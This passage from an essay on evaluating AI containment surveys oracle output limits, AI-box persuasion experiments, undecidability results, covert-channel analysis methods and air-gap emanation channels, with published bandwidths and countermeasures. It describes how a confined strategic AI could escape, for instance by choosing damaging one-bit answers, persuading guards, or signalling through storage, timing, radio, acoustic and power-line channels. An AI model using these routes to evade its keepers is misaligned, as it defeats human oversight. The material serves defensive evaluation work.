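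The proof-writing oracle whose checker outputs a single 0 or 1 is the extreme case, and pessimists call it nearly useless. *Relevant limited AI* objects that nobody has stated a plan for saving the world with such an oracle. That is a very high standard of usefulness, since a proof can be valuable to mathematicians without protecting anyone from a less careful developer's AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares care about that protection. They argue that if one company kept its AI too constrained to act, a more reckless company's AI would end up controlling the future. They also find the debate rather quaint now that companies are working hard to connect their systems to the internet. Both points bear on whether anyone will build a strict box and whether building one would be enough, but not on whether a given box contains its AI. Someone evaluating that box can take a narrower lesson from Alice and ask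 whether a person can check each planned output before acting on it.

### Answers of a few bits

*The AGI Containment Problem* describes the "strictest possible policy" as asking a small number of multiple-choice questions, on the grounds that a few bits leave no room for hidden messages or tricks. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives a limit for a filter that passes only outputs on a fixed list and replaces everything else with a single refusal. If the list has D entries, each message carries at most log₂(D + 1) bits, so seven permitted answers and a refusal allow at most three bits. The bound doesn't include information carried by the timing of an answer, so keepers would also have to release answers on a fixed schedule.

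Babcock and colleagues call a containment method light if it burdens developers about as much as using a software library, medium if it involves noticeable compromises, and heavy if it severely hinders the system's performance, development or usefulness. Restricting a system to multiple-choice answers is heavy because it makes the system less useful and much harder to study, even though studying it was the reason for containing it during testing.

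*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) examines how such a policy could fail. It assumes that at least one possible output would free the oracle and that the oracle would choose such an output if it could. The keepers must therefore restrict the oracle to a list of outputs that would not free it, for example by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones.

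Suppose the keepers trust any five-bit message but want to choose among 1,024 possibilities, which takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. They trust each half on its own, but the combination may not be safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if the keepers can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. A single oracle that cares about its reward over many questions poses the same problem, so the keepers should count bits over the box's whole life.

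A short answer can also change the thing it describes. In an experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Once people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would have been, plus 60 percent of the prediction. A company on course to earn 6 would earn 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6.

A counterfactual oracle is trained only on episodes in which nobody sees its answer, to remove any reward for influencing readers. When a network was trained this way, its error in those episodes fell to zero, while the predictions people did see stayed inaccurate. The design works only on a system that pursues the reward its designers specified, so an evaluator who assumes the worst about the system's motives cannot rely on it.

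*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses Lampson's example of the customer and her borrowed program to identify a further weakness in counting bits. An ordinary program that leaks does not select the most damaging part of her records, but a strategic one can use its single bit to reveal whether she is likely to default on a loan. If the receiver shares enough background knowledge to guess which question the bit answers, the sender needs no extra bits to specify it, and limiting the amount of information leaked then does almost nothing to limit the harm.

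Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which would restore the link: the sender is not strategic, the two parties share too little to single out a harmful fact, or the remaining capacity is smaller than the information in the most harmful fact. A contained superintelligence is assumed to be strategic, so it fails the first condition. It may fail the second whenever the receiver is a person. The third is hard to meet if the harmful fact is a yes or no, which takes at most one bit. Keepers who limit output to a few bits therefore also need to limit what anyone does based on a single answer.

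### What the role-plays can prove

Multiple-choice answers at least rule out conversation, which the best-known informal experiments on boxing tested. Yudkowsky played his games against human gatekeepers in private text chat. In the game that he and Soares describe, the other player agreed to pay $20 if persuaded, and Yudkowsky risked nothing. He won, and he says he did not do it by offering the gatekeeper $21 to concede. Other players, including one known as Tuxedage, later repeated the result.

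The stake shows that a gatekeeper can give in even when it costs money. But there were few games, the players had volunteered, and every gatekeeper knew that no real AI would go free, so the results provide little evidence about how a trained guard would act. Yudkowsky did not reveal how he won, so outsiders cannot judge whether his method would work on someone facing a real decision. Babcock and colleagues inferred that a superintelligence should do at least as well "if it can have a conversation with a human", but the games provide no evidence about unplanned channels.

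Controlled experiments now give better evidence about conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered online studies in which participants were randomly assigned to a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. Conversations with an AI about a neutral topic served as a control. The human persuaders could not paste in text written by an AI. The AI was more persuasive than the experts.

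So there is reason to worry about a chat window without extrapolating from Yudkowsky's skill to a superintelligence's. But the people in these studies were not guards with orders to refuse one particular request, and a guard can follow a rule without winning the argument. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds the danger that people may come to depend on the oracle, which requires no persuasion.

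### Limits that bind any intelligence

Whether a containment claim holds depends on the threat model, a description of what the adversary knows, wants and can do. Armstrong and O'Rourke treated their oracle as arbitrarily intelligent and determined to escape. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, defended studying the worst case because a solution to it would also cover easier cases. But if the adversary is assumed to be able to do anything, every containment claim is false by assumption, so the threat model has to specify some things that even a superintelligence cannot do.

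In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a 2025 summary of their report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater look for such limits in computational complexity, information theory, and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world. They want to build safeguards on these limits, as security engineers build protocols on basic components whose properties they understand.

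In the paper's worked example, two people exchange a message that an AI called AIvan tries to intercept. AIvan's assumed abilities grow from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and the defenders add a layer of protection with each increase. They move the keys offline, shield the equipment from radio waves, and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a truly random key as long as the message, discarded after one use.

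Some layers have a firmer basis than others. Without the key, a message encrypted with a one-time pad could be any message of the same length, so greater intelligence does not help the interceptor. Encryption meant to resist quantum computers depends on certain mathematical problems being hard, which nobody has proved. But the pad protects only the content of the message, and it fails if AIvan obtains the key from one of the people.

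Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people side channels, meaning that an attacker can use them to get round a protocol. They expect persuasion to be uncertain and to risk detection, and would make it harder by requiring several people to authorise an action or by dividing a secret among them. If an AI had an even chance of persuading each of three guards, and the outcomes were independent, it would persuade all three one time in eight. But the outcomes may not be independent, since an argument that works on one guard may well work on colleagues with the same training.

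All this is offered as a hypothesis, with no claim that perfect defence is possible. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* still asks what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.

Critics of the proposal reply that defenders would need to reassess their security repeatedly, which could take years, while an AI's abilities might grow much faster. Defenders would also have to protect weapons, power stations, water supplies and vehicles all over the world. Human attackers have already beaten several of the recommended measures. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached machines behind an air gap. The critics have a more favorable view of making an AI persuade several people in succession.

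The objection about scale counts heavily against a plan to harden a whole society and much less against a plan to secure one room. Speed matters in both cases, but procedures can reduce the advantage it gives. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* simulated agents searching for useful discoveries in a digital setting. A superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps had to wait for authorisation. The simulated agents could not skip the wait, however, and an evaluator has to establish whether a real system could.

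### A proof about every program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that the theory of computation makes total containment impossible in principle. If that were true of every box, the evaluator would not need to assess any further.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, somebody could write a program that used it to predict the program's own behavior and then did the opposite.

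Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a check that people make before running a program. A procedure called Harm examines the program and its input, and people run the program only if Harm reports that no human will be hurt.

1. Suppose that Harm always finishes and is always right.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T stops, carries out an action that harms people.
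3. Running T hurts nobody, because it is an isolated computation. The new program therefore does harm exactly when T stops.
4. Harm's verdict on the new program reveals whether T stops. No algorithm can do this for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

To apply the result to superintelligence, the paper assumes that such a system can run any program and that its input includes the state of the world.

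The third step assumes that an isolated computation harms nobody. A physical box is supposed to provide that isolation, but unplanned channels might prevent it. The theorem shows that no algorithm can sort all programs into those that are safe to let out and those that are not, which leaves open whether a box would leak.

It also leaves open what people can prove about a particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to illustrate the difficulty. These are simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop, and no general method can identify them all. In 2021, the case of machines with five internal states was unsettled because nobody had proved that about 40 remaining candidates would run forever. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. Yampolskiy, who is pessimistic about controlling superintelligence,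 agrees that people can fully verify a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe.

A checker that may answer "don't know" can be right every time it calls a program safe, though it will reject some safe programs. Alfonseca and colleagues' claim that the best practical outcome is a small but positive error rate therefore does not hold for such a checker. They object that methods of this kind handle only very restricted programs, whereas a useful superintelligence would be general and take the whole world as input. This is a good reason not to release a superintelligence based on reading its code, but it does not apply to a barrier that works whatever the program computes, such as having no receiver within range of the room.

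In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use the same mathematics to argue for building guarantees into an AI system's architecture, since nobody can test arbitrary AI models for good behaviour once they are built. The first guarantee would be that the system always stops after finitely many steps.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, extended the proof in a way that affects how evaluators should word their claims. He imagined a gatekeeper who must ensure that programs never open a safe. The gatekeeper can watch programs run and eventually catch any that breaks the rule, but no method of checking evidence can certify every program that follows it. For example, a program might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. To certify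 that program, the gatekeeper would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which says no such number exists.

A rule against leaking secrets is harder still. It requires a program to publish the same thing whichever of two secrets it is given. No method can confirm every violation, and none can confirm every case of compliance. If the program publishes a number when given one secret and has published nothing so far when given the other, the gatekeeper cannot tell whether the second run will never publish anything or is only slow.

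A deadline makes all these questions answerable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox until time is up. Pérez-Acle proved that, in the worst case, a checker that is always right can't be much faster than running the program until the deadline. In his simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the difficulties came from programs built to defeat the checker, not from typical ones. This is not very reassuring, because a superintelligence could write such a program.

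Claims about containment should therefore have a time limit. They should also specify what the observer can measure. Pérez-Acle's rule about secrets doesn't cover timing, so a program could satisfy it and still reveal the secret through how long it takes to answer.

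## Finding channels inside shared computers

An analyst has somewhere to start looking for channels when a containment claim specifies the observers and what they can measure. The oldest and best-developed methods search for channels inside a computer. From the 1970s, the US military wanted people with different clearances to share one machine, and needed assurance that secret data would not pass from one user's programs to another's. Its analysts could work from a manual, a specification or the source code, whereas nobody has a full description of a room and everything in it. An evaluator has the same advantage wherever a confined AI shares a processor, a disk or an operating system with software outside its box.

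### What one program changes and another notices

A channel may exist between two parties whenever they share a resource that one can alter and the other can observe. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, written for an early time-sharing system, gives the classic example of a storage channel, which uses a table with limited room. One program fills the last place or leaves it free, and another learns which by checking whether the table is full.

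*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), the US government's handbook on covert channels, breaks each channel into an internal variable, the operations that alter it and the operations that view it. The analyst has to find every such combination.

The variable does not have to hold anyone's data. Unix, for example, refuses to delete a directory that still has files in it. A user who tries to delete one and fails learns that it is not empty, even without clearance to see what it contains. Multics deleted such directories along with their contents, so it did not have this channel. Gligor thought changing Unix was undesirable because users' programs might depend on the refusal.

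Other channels remain no matter how the designers rewrite the rules. Lampson noted that programs on one processor slow each other down. Programs on separate processors still compete for the memory and wiring that the processors share. In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann (1992) traced many channels to the way systems allocate resources among users at different security levels. They argued that other allocation methods would be somewhat less efficient but have no inherent channels. But they did not think a general-purpose processor shared between levels could be both practical and secure.

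Gligor's guide also gives an example of an inward channel. Hidden code in an accounting program that prints cheques takes covert instructions from a user with no authority over payments, so the company pays somebody it should not. An evaluator testing a claim of "no effect outside" also has to look for this kind of channel, where the confined AI would take the place of the unauthorised user.

### Kemmerer's matrix

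In 1983 the computer scientist Richard Kemmerer turned the shared-resource principle into a procedure called the shared resource matrix. The analyst lists every operation that programs can request and every attribute of the resources they share, then marks which operations read each attribute and which modify it.

In a small example system, programs have three operations: they can lock or unlock a file, submit a file for printing, and show the print queue. The system refuses a print job if the file is locked or if the programs have used up their shared quota of disk space. Otherwise, it uses some of the quota and adds the job to the queue.

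| Operation | Lock | Quota left | Queue length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock or unlock a file | observes, modifies | | |
| Submit a print job | observes | observes, modifies | modifies |
| Show the queue | observes indirectly | observes indirectly | observes |

The analyst finds the indirect entries by following links. Anyone who can see the queue can see its length, which grows only if the file was unlocked and some quota remained. They can therefore learn something about the lock and the quota. The analyst keeps adding these entries until no more appear.

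These links matter when people try to restrict a program by taking away its operations. Suppose an outside program is only allowed to display the print queue, which looks harmless. If a third program regularly submits the same file for printing, the outside program can still detect when a confined program has locked that file, because the queue stops growing. The third program then relays the signal even though it was not written to do so.

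Next, the analyst examines each column that contains both a modification and an observation. Kemmerer allowed four verdicts: the two programs already have a legal channel, the observer gains nothing useful, the sender and receiver are the same program, or, if none of these applies, there is a potential covert channel.

All three columns in the table are potential channels between a confined program and an outside one. If designers gave each program its own quota and queue, and didn't let it see any others, only the program that used up a quota would detect the shortage, so the verdict for the quota and the queue would change to "same program". The lock would remain a potential channel, because the confined program could still lock a shared file and the outside program would still have its job refused.

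Analysts should be careful about labeling a route a "legal channel" when the confined program is an AI. In a military system that lets information flow freely from lower to higher clearances, another route in the same direction does no harm. But an AI's keepers allow its planned channel because they supervise or limit that channel. If they limit its answers to three bits, a second, covert route would let the AI exceed that limit, so the analyst should still count the route as a potential channel.

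The last step is to look for a way to use each potential channel. Some cannot be used. In Gligor's Unix example, reading and writing rely on the same internal function, but some paths through that function can be taken only during writing, so a program that is reading can never exploit them. Other channels depend on the state of the system. For example, creating a file uses up a free file record only if the file does not already exist.

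### Missed channels and false alarms

The accuracy of a matrix depends on the system description used to build it. Gligor's guide compares two searches of the file system in Xenix, a version of Unix, covering the same three internal variables. One used the reference manuals, and the other used automated analysis of the source code. The search based on the manuals missed about half the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. An evaluator who has only a vendor's manual should expect similar gaps.

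Automated analysis of code and formal specifications has the opposite fault of reporting channels that do not exist. The early tools identified the information flows in each statement, such as the flow from *b* to *a* when a program copies *b* into *a*, and flagged every flow they could not prove was allowed. An analysis of Honeywell's SCOMP system failed to prove 68 formulas, and only 14 of the flows behind them caused covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false alarms.

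People had to sort through the results. Gligor describes a more discriminating method, but applying it to Secure Xenix by hand took two programmer-years. That much work gave developers a strong incentive to search only the manual.

### Defining the absence of a channel

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined what it would mean for one party to have no channel to another, and called the property noninterference. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, says one party is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees.

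In notation, X is noninterfering with Y if

Y(w) = Y(w/X)

for every sequence of inputs w that ends with an input from Y. Here Y(w) is the output that Y receives from that last input, and w/X is the same sequence with all of X's inputs deleted. Y must receive the same output whether X was active or had never done anything.

The printing example fails this test. Let w be the sequence "X locks the file, then Y submits it". The system refuses Y's job. If we delete X's input, only Y's submission remains and the system accepts the job. The two outputs differ, so X interferes with Y. One such example disproves noninterference, but proving it requires covering every possible sequence.

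The definition covers whole sequences because an effect may appear late. A system might hold back X's input and reveal it to Y several steps later, and a check of Y's next output alone would miss that. In 1984, Goguen and Meseguer published the unwinding theorem, which lets analysts check single steps instead of sequences of unlimited length. Two states of the machine are equivalent for Y if Y can't tell them apart, now or later. The theorem states that X is noninterfering with Y exactly when every input from X leaves the machine in a state equivalent, for Y, to the one it was in before.

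Analysts using noninterference still have to decide which parts of the machine's state Y can see. Millen wrote in his 1999 retrospective, *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, that the difficulty is finding the best such view, because a poor one brings back the false alarms. Millen also thought people preferred the matrix because they could fill it in from just a summary of commands, though they shouldn't. Noninterference needs a precise model of the machine's states, inputs and outputs. When Gligor wrote, proving it by hand for a sizable system could be impractical, and no automated tool could handle one.

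The extra work of a noninterference proof leads to a stronger conclusion. A finished matrix lists candidate channels but may miss some, while a proof rules out every channel in the model, including those that nobody has imagined. The proof does not cover anything the model leaves out, such as the timing of replies, so even a fully verified operating-system kernel is only guaranteed against channels that its model includes.

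The same equation can express a claim of "no information in", with X as the outside world and Y as the confined AI.

### The disk quota that a proof left out

Millen had learned about incomplete models early in his career, while at MITRE, a US research organisation. A team there was building an experimental security kernel, the core of an operating system that enforces who may see what. He had just proved mathematically that the kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, the standard military rules. Roughly, those rules stop a program from reading data above its clearance or writing data to a lower level.

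At a meeting with the development team, the kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, explained that a program at a high level could signal to one at a lower level by using up the disk quota, because the lower program could detect that the space was gone. Millen, who called himself an "impressionable youngster", found this profoundly disturbing.

His proof was not at fault. Access-control models like Bell-LaPadula restrict the reading and writing of files and other objects that carry security labels. Gligor explains that covert channels use variables people do not normally think of as data, so these often have no label. The kernel could enforce every rule about files while information still passed between levels through the amount of free space.

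An analyst using Kemmerer's matrix could make the same mistake by leaving out the quota column. Following indirect links fills in more entries but never adds a column. The method improves on Lampson's list because analysts must compare every operation with every attribute, so they are less likely to overlook a combination. But it covers only the attributes that someone wrote down. A matrix based on the diagram of Thompson's evolved circuit would have had no column for the stray interactions between its cells.

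Dividing channels into storage and timing channels does not ensure that analysts will find them all. Millen joked that the two would have been easier to tell apart if a researcher named Schaefer had not come up with a channel that used a disk's moving arm. Wray (1992) questioned the division and discussed channels that do not clearly belong to either class. If different analysts search for each class, each may leave such a channel to the other.

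Whether anyone had really used covert channels to steal information was a sensitive question that went unanswered for many years. According to Millen, Bob Morris finally answered "Yes" at a workshop.

### What developers have had to do

The US Defense Department's evaluation criteria, first published in 1983 and known as the Orange Book, required developers to search for unplanned channels to earn its higher security ratings. The B2 rating required a thorough search for storage channels. B3 added timing channels, and A1 required formal methods as well. Developers also had to estimate how fast each channel could carry information.

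Gligor's guide interprets "thorough" to mean that evaluators must be able to repeat the search on test cases they choose. It rejects undocumented, improvised methods. The guide also recommends searching source code even at B2, where the criteria did not require it, because a search of informal specifications may be incomplete. Requiring a documented, repeatable search would be a good standard for AI containment too, because a reviewer who gets only a list of channels cannot tell whether a missing route was examined and dismissed or never considered.

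The guide excludes channels that only administrators and operators can exploit through trusted software, because those people could leak secrets more easily in other ways. This exclusion suits military computers better than AI containment. An operator guarding an AI may respond to a signal unknowingly or after being persuaded to, so the search should include the operator's console.

The present US control, *SC-31* in NIST's catalogue of security controls (reproduced by CSF Tools), is much less demanding. It calls for identifying potential covert channels and estimating their maximum bandwidth, and the organisation chooses whether to cover storage channels, timing channels or both. Optional additions are to test some of the channels for exploitability, reduce their bandwidth to a chosen limit, and measure bandwidth in the system's working environment.

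SC-31 is not in NIST's low, moderate or high baseline, the standard sets of controls from which organisations start, so an AI developer could adopt even the full high baseline without looking for covert channels. The accompanying guidance recommends covert channel analysis where information might cross between security domains, as it might with a contained AI, and notes that developers are best placed to find the channels. An evaluator should therefore ask specifically for the SC-31 analysis.

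### Automated search in 2025 and 2026

Machines now do much of the laborious work in a thorough search, and some of the most useful tools do not involve AI. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025) tested noninterference on real processors. Its tool ran random programs in compartments that were supposed to be isolated, such as two virtual machines on one chip. It kept the data in one compartment, the observer, the same, changed the data in the other, and checked whether the observer's measurements changed. By design, it ignored some leaks that ordinary operating systems tolerate, such as those that reveal which memory addresses a program has used.

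The tool tested almost 30 million programs across six Intel and AMD processors in 88 machine-days. It found four new leaks, along with all six known types that could occur in the configurations tested. One of the new leaks let one virtual machine read memory that another had recently used. The tool raised only two false alarms, a far better record than the early tools had, because the test reports differences that somebody could measure. A campaign that finds nothing doesn't rule out a leak, since other programs or measurements might still reveal one.

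*Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs* (Moreno Sánchez, Patrignani and colleagues, 2026) addresses a modern version of the missing column. Earlier tools described a processor's leaks using templates that people had written in advance. A template that can express only "this number is zero" cannot precisely describe a multiplier that runs faster when a number is zero or one. The new tool, MALCOS, builds its descriptions from smaller pieces instead. It still cannot describe leaks that depend on several instructions together, and it captures only the leaks that its test programs trigger.

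AI systems have gone further by finding leaks of a known kind in code that experts had already inspected. In August 2025 a system built by the company AISLE found a timing side channel in OpenSSL, the library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Fort (2025), in *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025*, reports that the flaw had gone unnoticed for about two years. It affected one signature method on one family of processors, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9231* rates it as moderate because an attack would need very precise measurements.

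AI can also suggest attributes that people had not listed. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model read documentation for iOS, the iPhone's operating system, and propose ways in which one app might learn about activity in another. Their system checked each idea against the documentation and the limits on ordinary apps, then tested whether it revealed anything. It accepted 39 channels that earlier studies of iOS had not reported. With every previously known channel excluded, the remaining ones still identified which of 100 apps was in use 95 percent of the time, so blocking only the published channels would have achieved little.

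The results don't show that the search was complete. Given the same instructions, three language models produced 39, 34 and 19 accepted channels. Each search stopped when fewer than a fifth of the proposals in a batch passed the checks, so some channels could easily have remained. Many proposals were also wrong, and the checks rejected 41 of the 80 from the most productive model.

In *ProcReverser*, Lyu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) automated a different part of the work, using AI agents to design and run experiments that establish how an undocumented processor behaves, including features that attacks could exploit. On one commercial chip, the agents reached the right answer in 81.3 percent of single attempts, and they answered 15 of the 16 scored questions correctly at least once in five attempts. But people had written the full set of 26 questions. During testing, the agents sometimes settled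 on an explanation without running the controls needed to rule out others, so the researchers added a step that sets each experiment's predictions in advance and checks the evidence against them.

Given these results, evaluators have little excuse for basing a search only on manuals, since code analysis and hardware testing no longer take years of expert labour. A search can also cover more than before, because a language model can now add columns that no person had thought of. But the results give no reason to treat any list of channels as complete. Stronger models will probably find more channels, and a superintelligence inside the box could run a similar search if it had the same documentation and could take measurements.

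Each tool also searches only the kinds of observation its designers chose. Oleksenko and colleagues measured traces left in a processor's cache, and MALCOS measured both those traces and running time. Xu and colleagues limited their search to what an ordinary app can measure through the operating system, and explicitly excluded direct measurements of power consumption and electromagnetic emissions. An evaluator has to put instruments around the machine to find channels of that sort.

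## Signals that isolated machines give off

An air-gapped machine has no network connection to other machines, but it still uses electricity and gives off heat, along with a little radio noise, sound and light. Security engineers call these by-products emanations. When they vary with the computation, someone outside with the right instrument may be able to work out part of it. *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* describes emanations as mostly unintended side effects of normal operation. It also says that only well-funded spies once had the equipment to read a screen from nearby, but that it has since become available to amateurs.

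An evaluator who has checked that no cable leaves the room still has to find out what signals the machine gives off. Armies have faced this problem since the Second World War, when competent designers sold them a machine with an unforeseen channel.

### Bell's cipher machine

The main public account of the signals that machines give off is *TEMPEST*, which the US National Security Agency wrote for its own staff and later declassified. TEMPEST was the agency's cover name for the problem. Schneier (2009), in *The Discovery of TEMPEST*, names Jeffrey Friedman as the author and dates the account to summer 1972.

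During World War II, the American army and navy encrypted teletype messages with one-time tapes, a paper form of the one-time pad. A Bell Telephone device, the 131-B2 mixer, did the encrypting. During a test at a Bell laboratory, a researcher happened to notice that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab showed a spike each time the mixer stepped. When he studied the spikes, he found that he could read the original message from them. An eavesdropper who picked up these signals could therefore read the message without breaking the encryption.

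The Signal Corps, the army's communications branch, doubted that anyone could exploit such faint signals in the field and asked for proof. Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cipher centre, and recorded for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75 percent of the text the centre had been processing.

Over the next six months or so, Bell identified three phenomena and suggested three remedies that engineers still use. Shielding encloses the source so that it radiates less energy. Filtering removes unwanted signals from power and communication lines. Masking hides the signal among others. Bell built a mixer with shielding and filtering, but had to encase it almost completely, so it shed heat poorly and was hard to maintain and operate. The Signal Corps rejected the mixer and instead told commanders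 to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around each communications centre. That zone would have reached only about 50 feet from the middle, so it would not have kept out the engineers on Varick Street.

After the war the people involved went home, officials dispersed or destroyed the files, and the problem was forgotten until 1951, when the CIA rediscovered it while experimenting with the same model of mixer. The CIA reported reading plain text a quarter of a mile down the signal line. Filters suppressed the signals on the wires fairly well, but not the radiation through the air. Under a new rule, cipher centres had to control the area within 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletypewriters at once to mask the signals, or obtain a waiver.

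The NSA account calls the 200-foot figure "quite arbitrary". It was the largest zone that officials thought most stations could maintain, though they knew that interception at that range would be extremely difficult with the instruments of the time. The account also says that some radiated signals travel half a mile or more, and that signals on power lines or water pipes may travel over a mile. An evaluator who finds a safe distance in a standard should check whether it was based on measurements or only on the space available.

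Every other cipher machine the agency tested also radiated. In machines with rotors, the voltage on the power line varied with the number of rotors moving. Several fixes failed. Engineers modified teletypewriters to produce one spike for each character instead of five, but the height of the spike still depended on the character, and analysts could read it quickly. Ordinary soundproofing tiles removed echoes, which made eavesdropping easier with a microphone inside the room. Friedman admitted that finding new leaks had gone faster than suppressing them, and suspected that people found attack more exciting.

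All of these leaks were accidental, but a contained AI might signal on purpose. Academic researchers have spent years measuring what a deliberate sender can achieve.

### Published rates, by class

The usual experiment starts with hostile software already running on an air-gapped computer. The software encodes data by varying something the computer emits, and a receiver within range decodes it. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) sorts the methods into electromagnetic, optical, acoustic and other methods, the last of which include heat and power lines.

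The channels in the table below transmit using only a computer's normal parts, except for one slow optical experiment that added lights. Most of the figures come from a comparison in *LED-it-GO* (2017). The fastest radio figures and the power-line rate come from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

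| Class | Published rate | Published range | Needed at the receiving end | Standard countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic | 1 to 4,800 bits a second; 300,000 in the fastest case | About 5 to 10 metres; point-blank for the fastest case, which still managed 100,000 bits a second through 15 cm of concrete | A radio receiver | Shielding and distance |
| Acoustic | Under 100 bits a second with ultrasound; 900 to 10,000 bits an hour from fans and disks | About 15 metres | A microphone | Sound-deadening walls, no microphones |
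| Optical | 15 to 4,000 bits a second | Line of sight | A camera or light sensor | No windows, no cameras |
| Thermal | 1 to 8 bits an hour | 40 cm | A neighbouring computer with a temperature sensor | Space between machines |
| Power line | 1,000 bits a second | Along the wiring | A probe on the wiring | Filters and a separate supply |

Electromagnetic channels are the fastest and can pass through walls. Researchers have found them in many components, and *RAMBO* (2024) added memory chips to those its research group had already identified. The title of *COVID-bit* (2022) recommends keeping at least two metres from an air-gapped computer, but several channels in the table reach further, so a safe distance for one source may be too short for another in the same class.

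Acoustic channels show why removing parts one at a time is risky. High-security sites remove loudspeakers, so researchers turned to the noise of fans and hard disks. Sites may also ban microphones, but *COVID-bit* cites an experiment in which two computers communicated by ultrasound using only their speakers. A barrier that absorbs sound works against all of these, and sometimes a simple one is enough. The NSA found that a sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone usually spoiled the recording.

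Light is easier to block, since any opaque wall blocks it. Heat carries signals so slowly that it matters mainly when two computers stand side by side, but then it can carry them both ways.

Power lines need separate attention because they run through the shielding. *PowerHammer* (2018) introduced them to the air-gap literature. MIRI's survey gives 1,000 bits a second for a software-only attack, but several million for a purpose-built transmitter, such as a home powerline modem. The gap is similar for sound in solids, where researchers using purpose-built devices sent over 17 million bits a second through 63.5 mm of steel. An evaluator can therefore use the figures for ordinary hardware only after an inspection has shown that nobody added other hardware.

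A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure used as shielding, blocks high-frequency radio very well, but slow magnetic fields pass through it. According to MIRI, one experiment used such fields to send 40 bits a second through a cage to a receiver 1.5 metres away. Armstrong's ideal box, a metal cage inside a concrete bunker, would still leak this way, although the bunker's thickness might keep any receiver out of range.

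### Radio reception without a radio

Most of this literature deals with data leaving a machine. The few earlier experiments on sending data in relied on a sensor in the target, such as a camera, a microphone or a thermometer. Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025), in *Talking to the Airgap*, tested 14 small devices that had no radio, including hardware wallets for cryptocurrency and a drone. All of them picked up radio signals because ordinary circuit-board wiring acted as an aerial, so removing a machine's sensors may not be enough to keep data out. One standard development board received 1,000 bits a second without errors from 20 metres away, even with no line of sight, and the highest rate reported was 100,000 bits a second.

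Layzell's evolved oscillators had accidentally picked up signals from laboratory computers in the same way. The new study shows that the effect is common and that a systematic search can find it, so designers can test for it. Staat and colleagues evaluated shielding and more careful circuit layout as countermeasures.

When davidad claimed that keepers can stop information from leaking into a box, he assumed a program that only computes a fixed function and cannot observe anything else about its hardware. The software in these experiments had low-level control of its processor and could read the processor's voltage measurements. It also had help from people outside, who knew the device's design and operated a transmitter to send it signals. The experiments therefore don't refute his argument for the strict sandbox he described, but they are evidence against the security of any box in which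 the AI can run its own code directly on the hardware. The researchers tested only small embedded devices, so the experiments don't show how a data-centre processor would behave.

### What the laboratory results are worth

Researchers continue to report new channels. *SmartAttack* (2025) used a smartwatch as the receiver, and *SPECTER* (2026) signalled by controlling the power a computer supplies to its USB devices. A list of known channels certified at the start of 2025 would already have needed several revisions.

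Most newly discovered channels belong to known classes. A shielded room weakens radio noise whichever component emits it, so it offers some protection against radio channels that nobody has discovered yet. MIRI's survey argues that the independent physical routes out of a data centre are few enough to cover completely. It lists electromagnetic waves; sound in air, solids and cooling water; electrical signals in power lines and cooling water; and people carrying things in or out. It excludes slow channels, such as heat and magnetism, because they can carry so little information.

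The author describes the claim that this list of routes is complete as a strong one, and asks for criticism. It is more believable than a claim to have listed every leaky component, because energy can travel in only a few known ways. Lampson was trying to list every variable that a program might exploit, which has no such limit. But even with a complete list of routes, an evaluator would not know where the receivers are. In *SPECTER* the responding device is plugged into the computer. A shield around both would not separate them, so the remedy is to remove the device.

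The experiments also rely on assumptions that favor the attacker. Park and colleagues state two of them, that hostile software has already infected the machine and that nothing interferes with the signal. A receiver must also be waiting within range. Park and colleagues add that real attacks face many limits on distance and speed.

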